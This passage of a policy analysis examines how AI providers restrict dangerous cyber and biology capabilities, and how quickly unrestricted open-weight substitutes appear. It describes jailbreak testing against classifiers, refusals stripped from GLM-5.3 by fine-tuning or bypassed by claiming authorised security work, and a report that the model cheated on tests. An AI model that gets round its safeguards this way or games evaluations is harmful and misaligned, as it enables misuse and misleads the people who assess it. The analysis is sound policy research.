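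One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since the company judged no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic now called its safeguards robust enough, after several months of work on them. This claim is hard to reconcile with what it had written a week earlier, although it had been testing the safeguards throughout the weeks before the launch.

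Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable, classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block because it worried about well-resourced groups and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Organisations given Mythos 5 got it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards, so that each group would get only what its work required.

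Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past these safeguards on a wide range of tasks, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, and relies on monitoring to catch that person before the method spreads.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government appeared worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users, so it cut off everyone. A provider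 can enforce a rule about nationality only if it has verified its customers' nationality.

Anthropic objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without any jailbreak. If so, the order did little to reduce the risk the government had identified. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again a few days before it lifted all the controls. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 100. Fable became available again on 1 July.

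Since then Anthropic has widened access to Mythos. In August it made the model available to business customers through Claude Security. In October it opened the model to applicants in all three tiers of its verification programme, including independent researchers and other individuals who pass an identity check and do security work. It moved the original Glasswing members into the highest tier. Anthropic may still refuse organisations in places where the authorities could compel them to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

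Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, kept the same division between a public model with safeguards and a model for vetted users. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the fall in blocks alone can't show this, because it could come from fewer false alarms or from more missed misuse.

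OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. *Path to Astra* (2026) named it as OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's risk framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said the release began with a limited set of organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI said it would widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. By November it also had a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which could find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

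The public models already have much of the ability that these companies are trying to restrict. When Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which the company sells to the public with safeguards, rediscovered 81.3% with those safeguards switched off. Unvetted customers therefore have access to a model nearly as good at this task as Mythos, and the main barrier to using it this way is a classifier that screens each request.

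## Can a provider recognise harm when it sees only part of the task?

A provider often can't recognise harm from part of a task, because whether an answer does harm depends on what the customer does with it. A classifier that screens requests one at a time can catch someone who asks for ransomware, but much of the work in a large harmful project is ordinary. A provider has a better chance if it looks at all of a customer's requests together, and a better one still if it knows what the same customer has asked other providers. Honest customers lose some privacy in both cases, and competition law may limit what providers can share with each other.

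### Why a basic service is hard to judge

*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an object-recognition service that one customer might use to track warehouse stock and another for video surveillance. In both cases the provider receives pictures and returns the names of the objects in them. It would learn more from the software the customer has built around the service, but it usually sells the service on demand and may never speak to the customer.

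The problem is worse for services low in Shah's tree, because they are used in many different tasks. If a customer asks an assistant to follow a named woman around a city, the purpose is plain. But a request to a vision service to find the faces in 500 street photographs might come from a stalker, a newspaper blurring passers-by, or a council counting pedestrians.

Agents may make harm easier for providers to recognise. When a customer gives a whole job to one agent, the company running the model sees the plan as well as the individual steps. This helps only if the customer does the whole job with that company's model.

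### Secure parts can make an insecure system

Since the 1980s, computer security researchers have studied a more exact version of this problem, asking whether a system built from secure parts must itself be secure. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines this question. Such a system can be insecure. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains that many confidentiality properties fail when engineers connect two systems so that each exchanges messages with the other and with the outside world.

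Suppose a machine receives confidential alerts, and its owner doesn't want outsiders to know whether any have arrived. Each evening the machine publishes whether the number of messages it handled that day was odd or even, as a crude check that none went missing. It also sends a random number of dummy messages, so outsiders can't learn anything about the alerts from what it publishes. A second machine works the same way.

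Now an engineer connects the two machines so that each also receives the other's dummy messages. Both now count every dummy message, but only the first still receives alerts from outside. If one publishes "odd" and the other "even", an outsider knows that at least one alert arrived. Each machine still works as designed, but the dummy messages no longer hide anything because they cancel out when the outsider compares the two results.

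McLean shows that some security properties still hold when engineers connect systems in a line, and a few hold even with feedback, where a system's output can affect what it later receives. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that non-interference, roughly the requirement that secret activity makes no difference to what outsiders see, still holds when systems are connected without feedback. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves it. An engineer who controls the whole design can therefore choose parts and connections that keep it secure. The provider of a basic AI service can't do this, because the customer chooses the connections and may get other parts elsewhere.

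These theorems are about leaking secrets, so they are only an analogy for misuse. Direct evidence from AI comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025), which found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. A developer that tests only its own model before release may therefore underestimate the risk.

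### How much pooled records help

Suppose that the odds of a customer being malicious are 1 to 10,000, and that malicious customers are three times as likely as honest ones to make a certain kind of suspicious request. Each such request then multiplies the odds by 3:

Odds after n suspicious requests = (1 / 10,000) × 3ⁿ

Two requests raise the odds to 9 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.1%. Eight raise them to 6,561 to 10,000, or about 40%. If four providers have each received two of the eight requests, none has much reason to look at the customer, although together they have enough evidence to justify an investigation. If one doesn't cooperate, the other three have six requests between them, which gives a probability of about 7%.

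The calculation assumes that the requests are independent once we know whether the customer is malicious. This is often false for honest customers. Someone who analyses malware for a living will make many suspicious requests for the same reason, so each one after the first adds little evidence. If the first request multiplies the odds by 3 and each later one by only 1.5, eight requests give a probability of about 0.5% that the customer is malicious.

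The calculation also leaves out ordinary requests, which are evidence of honesty. If 30% of a malicious customer's requests look suspicious and 10% of an honest customer's do, each ordinary request multiplies the odds that the customer is malicious by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the customer made ten ordinary requests as well as the eight suspicious ones, the probability of malice falls from 40% to about 5%. A provider that counts only suspicious requests will be too quick to suspect its busiest customers.

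### Monitoring an account over time

A single provider can start by looking for signs of misuse in its own records. Javadi and colleagues point out that AI companies already keep some of the records they need because they charge by the request. They suggest several signs of misuse for a service that analyses faces. A very high rate of requests, or a large number of different faces over time, might indicate mass surveillance. Repeated searches for one person might mean that the customer is tracking them. A customer who looks for both faces and placards in the same pictures may be identifying protesters, but the provider would notice this only by comparing records from two services.

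To detect unforeseen dangers, a provider can look for sudden changes in a customer's behaviour or for customers who behave unlike the others. Javadi, Norval and colleagues tested parts of this idea in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*. Grouping similar faces showed promise for estimating how many different people a customer had analysed, and grouping customers by their patterns of use could pick out unusual ones. But unusual customers aren't necessarily malicious, since a start-up's usage will also change sharply if its app becomes popular overnight.

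Monitoring of this kind would also depend on keeping flagged requests for longer than 30 days, Anthropic's default for Mythos data. If the eight requests arrive evenly over four months, a provider that looks back only 30 days sees about two at a time and never gets beyond 0.1%.

An account may also represent thousands of people. A company that builds a homework app on a general model sends all its users' requests through its own account, so eight suspicious requests may come from eight different pupils. The provider can't tell whether they do unless the company labels each user's requests, which gives the provider more information about people who are not its direct customers.

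European privacy law restricts how providers can monitor customers for misuse. Javadi and colleagues think a provider would probably need explicit consent before analysing sensitive personal data for this purpose. But if a customer submits pictures of a crowd, the provider can't find out whose consent it needs without first analysing the pictures. A law that required monitoring might remove this obstacle. Providers could also rely on usage totals and request rates, which are less likely to count as personal data, but they would learn much less about what a customer is doing.

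Javadi and colleagues also thought some providers might prefer to "play dumb" about illegal activity by their customers. Under the EU's liability rules at the time, a company that discovered such activity had to act quickly or risk becoming liable for it.

### Sharing information between providers

The main channel for sharing information between the large American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement by March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as ways of getting round their safeguards; attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

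The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) said the details of how members used the agreement were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) is a little more specific. Members had exchanged safety procedures, collections of jailbreaks and information about security vulnerabilities, and the Forum planned to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership.

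The Forum lists "potential threat actors" among what members may share, but it doesn't mention pooling customers' request histories. Sharing jailbreaks lets every member fix the same weakness, though it doesn't help them spot a customer who makes two mildly suspicious requests to each of four companies and never tries to get round a safeguard.

Members came closer to pooling evidence about customers in 2026, when they began working together to stop others from copying their models by distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect attempts that broke their terms of service, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement. Distillation is a good candidate for shared detection because it takes many answers, most of which may look ordinary. The companies also have a strong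 commercial reason to stop it, since US officials estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. They gain much less from warning a rival about a customer who may be planning a crime.

Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies were unsure how much competition law let them share, even about distillation. In June, the Forum's executive director asked for clearer guidance in a statement to a US House of Representatives committee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

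The most useful American precedent is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as attack signatures, not commercially sensitive information about prices, costs or customers. A file on a suspicious customer is harder to classify because it is both evidence of a threat and information about a rival's business. If several providers then agreed to refuse that customer, their agreement might look like a boycott.

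People disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. OpenAI's policy chief said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But writers at Just Security, a website on law and national security, argue that antitrust fears are a central reason why developers don't work together more. Both sides may be right, since a company can have a good legal case and still avoid sharing information because regulators' guidance doesn't stop private parties from suing.

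A bill introduced in Congress in July would reduce this uncertainty. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), companies could share information about certain AI security risks, including theft and distillation, and help each other address them. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and they would have to prove that the protection applied to them.

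Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. By early November the Senate hadn't begun debating that bill on the floor, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House version would also extend a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Without an extension, that law expires on 11 December 2026.

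### Reporting to a central body, as banks do

Banks have a similar problem, because a criminal can move money in many small payments through several banks. In many countries the law requires a bank to report suspicious transactions to a government office, usually without telling the customer. The bank doesn't have to prove that anyone has committed a crime, and US law protects it from lawsuits over the report. Since every bank reports to the same office, analysts there can connect payments that no single bank could.

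AI providers could report suspicious customers in the same way, which would mostly avoid the need for rivals to exchange customer information. But somebody has to decide how suspicious a customer must be before a provider reports them. In the example above, each of the four providers sees two requests and estimates a 0.1% chance that the customer is malicious. If providers report only customers who are probably malicious, none of them reports this one, and the central body has nothing to combine. Reporting everyone at 0.1% would mean reporting about 1,100 honest customers for each malicious one.

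Meserole advised Congress to favour meaningful, actionable information over volume. That is sensible if people have to read every report, but it would exclude the weak evidence that makes pooling useful. Banks have a reason to report too much, because regulators are more likely to punish a missed report than an unnecessary one. AI providers under similar rules would probably report too much as well.

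Providers could reduce the burden by sending numbers instead of requests. In the example, each would report that its evidence multiplies the odds by 9, and the central body would multiply the four figures to get 6,561. It would ask to see the requests only if the combined estimate passed some threshold. The body would have to know that the four accounts belong to one person, so it could miss someone who uses a different false identity with each provider. It would also hold a record of which AI services a great many innocent people use, even if it never read their requests.

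Even with the combined evidence, a 40% estimate means that about six in ten of the customers under suspicion are honest. An honest customer who loses an account with one provider can usually go to another, but if providers act on shared suspicions, she may lose access to all of them. A 40% estimate is therefore a reason for someone to investigate her, but a poor reason to cut her off automatically. She should also be able to appeal, which is difficult if, as in banking, nobody is allowed to tell her that a report exists.

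## How long does a restriction last before an unrestricted equivalent appears?

In the best-documented case so far, an unrestricted model came close to the restricted one after about five months. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Around the end of August, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview on a demanding test of hacking ability. Most recent estimates put the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones (usable only through the developer's interface) at three to seven months.

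The chance of finding a substitute (s in the formula for risk removed) stays low while no substitute exists. Once anyone can download one, s is close to 1 for people able to run it.

### Where substitutes come from

Most substitutes come from independent development. Rival companies use similar methods and hardware, so they tend to reach the same abilities, sometimes without aiming for them. In its description of *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, and that all the improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of data. Z.ai says cyber ability developed faster than it expected, and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws. It announced the two models only two months apart. A government watching for huge new training runs could easily have missed this one.

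Someone can also assemble a substitute from weaker parts. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* (2026) mentions that the Chinese security firm 360 has a system combining AI models with security data and automated tools. The firm said in June that the system had matched Mythos, but nobody had independently verified this. If the claim is true, 360 built an equivalent to a restricted service from services that Anthropic didn't control.

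Distillation can shorten the wait because it leaves the second developer less to work out. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models. They hadn't proved it, and the model's developer, Z.ai, didn't respond to a request for comment. Restricting a model makes it harder to distill because people without access can't collect its answers, so a restriction may slightly delay an unrestricted equivalent.

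Someone who steals a model's parameters doesn't need to develop an equivalent, because they have the original without the checks that the provider runs on its own servers. They may also keep the theft secret. The published estimates of the lag don't cover theft.

### Open release can't be undone

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers who publish a model's parameters permanently give up the controls that come with hosting it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 when the US government objected to it in June, but Z.ai can't switch off copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines.

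Z.ai tried to limit misuse of GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the parameters for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. CNA reports that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. But Z.ai can verify only people who use the model through its own service, and anyone who downloads the model can skip the screening and monitoring, which leaves only the training to refuse malicious tasks.

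GLM-5.3's built-in refusals didn't last long. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers published altered versions within days of the launch. Anthropic's researchers made their own altered version and tested it on three sets of harmful requests. On two of them, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model kept broadly the same general scientific ability. The researchers could also often get round the unaltered model's refusals by presenting a request as authorised security work.

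### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research organisation Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

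"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch refitted its index many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi's score was lower, but both scores are uncertain by several points, so a rule like Epoch's can treat the two models as equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

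Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. And the leading companies don't always release their best models, so the index may leave out the most capable ones.

AISI tested the hacking ability of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks that ranged from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

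AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The network it describes in detail has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and hadn't been a leading cyber model even when new. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

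AISI's figures apply only to cyber, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so a government can't use them to estimate how long a restriction on a protein-design service would last. The lag varies between subjects. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar overall to a model six months older, but on cyber to one only four months older. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

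Some earlier gaps were longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took open-weight models more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. Epoch's average gap for January 2023 to October 2025 was only three months, but it covers many tests over nearly three years, so it can easily include one gap that long.

The trend is also unclear. Epoch's average lag grew from three months to four, while AISI's range shrank. The two sources measure different abilities and compare different periods, so both findings could be right, but together they are a poor basis for predicting next year's lag.

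### Has a free model matched Mythos Preview?

GLM-5.3 has nearly matched Mythos Preview on one difficult test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

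Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start before attackers got similar models, but concluded from its tests that "those models have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In June, the company had expected many rivals to have such models within six to twelve months. One rival took less than three months and released its model for free. An AISI official had also warned in early June that open-weight models might soon have abilities like those of Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

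Broader tests give different estimates of how far GLM-5.3 is behind the frontier. CAISI estimated in September that it was about four months behind the American frontier on cyber, in a comparison that included models available only to vetted customers. Four months before late August is late April, shortly after Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI's cyber index, originally built from about fifteen benchmarks, shows a longer lag. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. That far before GLM-5.3's release is about February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On that estimate, GLM-5.3 may match Mythos Preview at attacking V8 but not at hacking in general.

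*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular that also suggest some caution. GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once and never finished the other 10. Pogorelec also notes that a model can score well on some tests by remembering code it saw in training.

GLM-5.3 can do real damage without matching Mythos Preview at everything. Working for a day, with less than an hour of an Anthropic researcher's time, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Someone who has such an attack has little reason to care how the model does on the other tests.

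Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently checked when it published them, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into attacks. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 therefore completed only 25 more tasks in the extra four hours, compared with 66 for Mythos 5, so the gap may be widest on long jobs.

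Progress toward a substitute is also uneven. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released between Z.ai's two models, beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench with a score of 32%, according to CAISI. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on the same test, according to The Decoder. Someone who judged the lag by Kimi K3 in the summer could reasonably have expected the restriction on Mythos Preview to last much longer than it did.

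### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A restriction weakens further as the substitute gets cheaper to run. At first, running it privately requires renting or buying expensive servers, but later it may run on an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. Someone who wants to run a model at home, where no hosting company can see the requests, may therefore have to wait several months longer than someone willing to use a server.

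Estimates of how fast the cost falls vary enormously. AISI compared models of similar hacking ability at the prices their makers advertised:

| Older closed model and newer open-weight model | Cost per short task | Cost of one run on a simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 and $6.12 | $85 and $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 and $0.28 | $85 and $1.19 |

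GLM-5.2 roughly halves the cost, while V4-Pro cuts it by a factor of 45 on the short tasks and 71 on the networks. Both are four or five months newer than the models they replace.

Part of the explanation is that the two columns measure different things. Each network run had the same limit on the amount of text the model could process, so the last column mostly compares prices for the same amount of text. It doesn't show the cost of a successful attack, since V4-Pro made much less progress on the network than Opus 4.5. The short-task figures include only tasks that both models solved every time, presumably the easier ones. On a task that V4-Pro solves once in ten attempts, the saving would be much smaller. Prices also depend on what each company chooses to charge.

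The computing needed to train a substitute is just as hard to estimate. Epoch's data include estimates of the computing used to train some models. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 had 21 months earlier, with about a sixth of the computing. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 2.8 each year. But Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, slightly outscored Grok 4, which was less than seven months older, with about one eighty-sixth of the computing. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of more than 3,000 each year.

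The second figure is unreliable. Epoch calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and Grok 4 probably used an unusually large amount of computing for its score, since GPT-5 did better a month later with about an eighth as much. Comparing an inefficient model with an efficient one makes progress look faster than it is. A better estimate would compare the models that reached a given score with the least computing at each date, and would include the computing used in failed experiments during their development.

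### The adaptation buffer

In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, coined the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. AISI uses "preparation time" for much the same idea, the period when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have anything similar.

How much a restriction helps depends on how long it lasts and how long defenders need:

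Exposed time = max(0, D − L)

D is the time defenders need to prepare, and L is the time until an unrestricted equivalent appears. Exposure is D − L, or zero if L is longer than D.

Suppose defenders need 12 months to prepare. With no restriction, L is zero and they are exposed for all 12 months. If the restriction lasts four to seven months, as AISI's lags suggest, they are exposed for five to eight. For Mythos Preview, defenders who started on 7 April 2026 would be ready in April 2027, about seven months after GLM-5.3 became available.

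While D is larger than L, installing repairs a month sooner helps exactly as much as restricting the model for another month. Once L exceeds D, a longer restriction adds nothing, because defenders are already prepared.

D is harder to measure than L, and the 12 months are only an example. Somebody has to repair each of the thousands of flaws that Project Glasswing's members found, and then get the repair to users. Releasing a repair is itself dangerous, because it can show attackers where the flaw is. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A defender who finds a flaw early and publishes the repair may therefore have much less time to get it to users before attackers can exploit the flaw.

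The formula also assumes that defenders begin work on the first day, whereas Anthropic admitted them in stages. If a defender gets access a months after the restriction begins, the formula becomes:

Exposed time = max(0, a + D − L)

If D is 12 months and L is five, a founding member of Glasswing has an a of zero and is exposed for seven months. An organisation that joined in June has an a of two and is exposed for nine months. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software and first got access in October has an a of six and is exposed for 13 months, a month longer than if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

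The restriction helps a defender only if a is smaller than L. This condition somewhat understates the restriction's benefit, since the volunteer could have used other models in the meantime or had help from a Glasswing member. Still, a provider that expects a substitute in five months has little time to decide whom to give access to.

### Why exposure could be shorter or longer

An unrestricted model may match a restricted one on benchmarks before criminals can do much with it. AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. Criminals also need time to learn a new tool and fit it into their work. Both factors would make the practical lag longer than the measured one and shorten the period of exposure.

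Other errors would mean that exposure lasts longer than estimated. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its set-up to get the best from them, as a determined attacker would. More importantly, researchers can date only the equivalents they know about, and a government or criminal group that builds or steals one has good reason to hide it. A restriction therefore stops working no later than the release of the first open-weight equivalent, and may stop working against a well-funded spy agency months earlier.

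Defenders also have to prepare for new abilities before they have dealt with the old ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 before GLM-5.3 appeared, and it released Mythos 5.2 in November. Suppose the lag stays at five months and every advance takes 12 months to prepare for. In November 2026, attackers would have the abilities that the best models had in June, while defenders would be ready only for those of November 2025, seven months earlier. A year later, the gap would still be seven months. Defenders eventually catch up with each advance, but because new ones keep arriving, they are always exposed to some of them.

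The outlook is less bleak because preparation for one advance often helps with the next. A hospital that learns to install patches within a week can do so regardless of which model found the flaw, so its D will be shorter next time.

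## What happens when some providers do not restrict access?

A malicious applicant needs only one provider to accept them, so careful checks at most companies achieve little if a few others sell an equivalent service to anyone who pays. This problem is separate from how long a substitute takes to appear, because it arises when equivalents are already on sale.

### One acceptance is enough

Suppose that N companies sell equivalent services and each refuses a malicious applicant with probability q. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is qᴺ, so:

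Chance that at least one accepts = 1 − qᴺ

If q is 0.95, the chance is 5% with one provider, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50. If one of the 50 checks nobody, the chance is 100%, however careful the other 49 are.

The same arithmetic gives s, the chance that a refused applicant finds a substitute. Someone refused by one of 20 such providers still has 19 to try, so s is about 62%. To bring the overall chance of getting access down to 5%, each of the 20 would have to refuse 99.7% of malicious applicants, and each of 50 would have to refuse 99.9%. Checks that strict would probably turn away many more honest customers.

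The formula overstates the risk in a market where every provider checks applicants, because the providers' decisions aren't independent. A forged passport that fools one company will often fool the next, and a clumsy forgery may fail everywhere. In the extreme case, 5% of malicious applicants have documents that fool every provider and the rest have documents that fool none. Fifty providers would then let in no more malicious applicants than one would. But if even one provider doesn't ask for documents, malicious applicants can get access there without a forgery.

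Applying repeatedly also carries some risk for the applicant. Suppose that each refusal has a 2% chance of leading to a police investigation, and that there are plenty of providers to try. Someone who keeps applying then has about a 72% chance of getting the service before an investigation begins. An applicant who knows which provider is the most careless can avoid most of that risk by applying there first.

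### Why a company might not bother

Suppose a malicious customer who gets the service will do $100 million of damage. A perfect check would cost each provider $2 million, including lost sales. There are 20 providers, and each one's current checks refuse 95% of malicious applicants. If one provider adopts the perfect check, the chance that at least one provider accepts the customer falls from 64% to 62%, which prevents about $1.9 million of expected damage. The check costs slightly more than that, and nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the company.

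If all 20 companies adopt the check, they spend $40 million and prevent $64 million of damage. The last to adopt prevents $5 million of that damage, because no other company still offers access without the check. A company that cares about the public should therefore adopt the check if it expects the rest to do so, and may reasonably hesitate if it doesn't. A company that cares only about profit has no reason to adopt it, whatever the others do, unless it would have to pay for the damage. It may even gain by not adopting the check, since honest customers who dislike handing over a passport will switch to it.

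A well-known company has some reason to be careful because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation, but a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name has much less to lose.

Providers police their customers when abuse costs them money. *From Volume to Value* (Agar, 2026) describes how Chutes, which sells access to open-weight models, cut its losses early that year. It changed its subscriptions after three or four companies ran commercial traffic through a $20 monthly plan, using up to $6,400 worth of service per account. It also removed a free quota offered to about 11,000 users. A blackmailer who pays full price causes no such loss, so Chutes has no similar commercial reason to look for him.

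### Good intentions are not enough

Even if every provider is well-meaning, one of them may release something that should have been withheld. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who can each take a step that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but if each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse.

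Suppose five laboratories are each deciding whether to publish the parameters of a similar model. Publication would do harm, which we score as −1. Each laboratory estimates the score with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Each has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. The chance that at least one does is 58% with five laboratories and 82% with ten. The most optimistic laboratory therefore determines whether a model is published, even though its staff may have been as careful as everyone else's.

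Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. They could discuss the decision together first or defer to the majority. A laboratory that knew four others had withheld similar models would treat that as evidence that it had missed a danger. But companies also withhold models so they can sell access to them, and those decisions are poor evidence of danger.

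*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points to the original paper's concession that the historical record does not support its principle. A rule that favours the majority would have held back people who were right when most of their contemporaries were wrong. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general habit, but it has less force against coordinating on whether to publish a model's parameters, because publication can't be reversed and a laboratory that waits can still publish later.

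### Networks designed to have no gatekeeper

Some developers object to gatekeepers and have built marketplaces without them. SingularityNET, founded in 2017 by a group including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is structured much like the collection of services that Drexler described. A developer runs an AI service on a server and lists it in a registry on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. SingularityNET's published code lets customers search the registry by organisation, service name or tag. Customers pay through an escrow contract, a program that holds the money and releases it to the developer.

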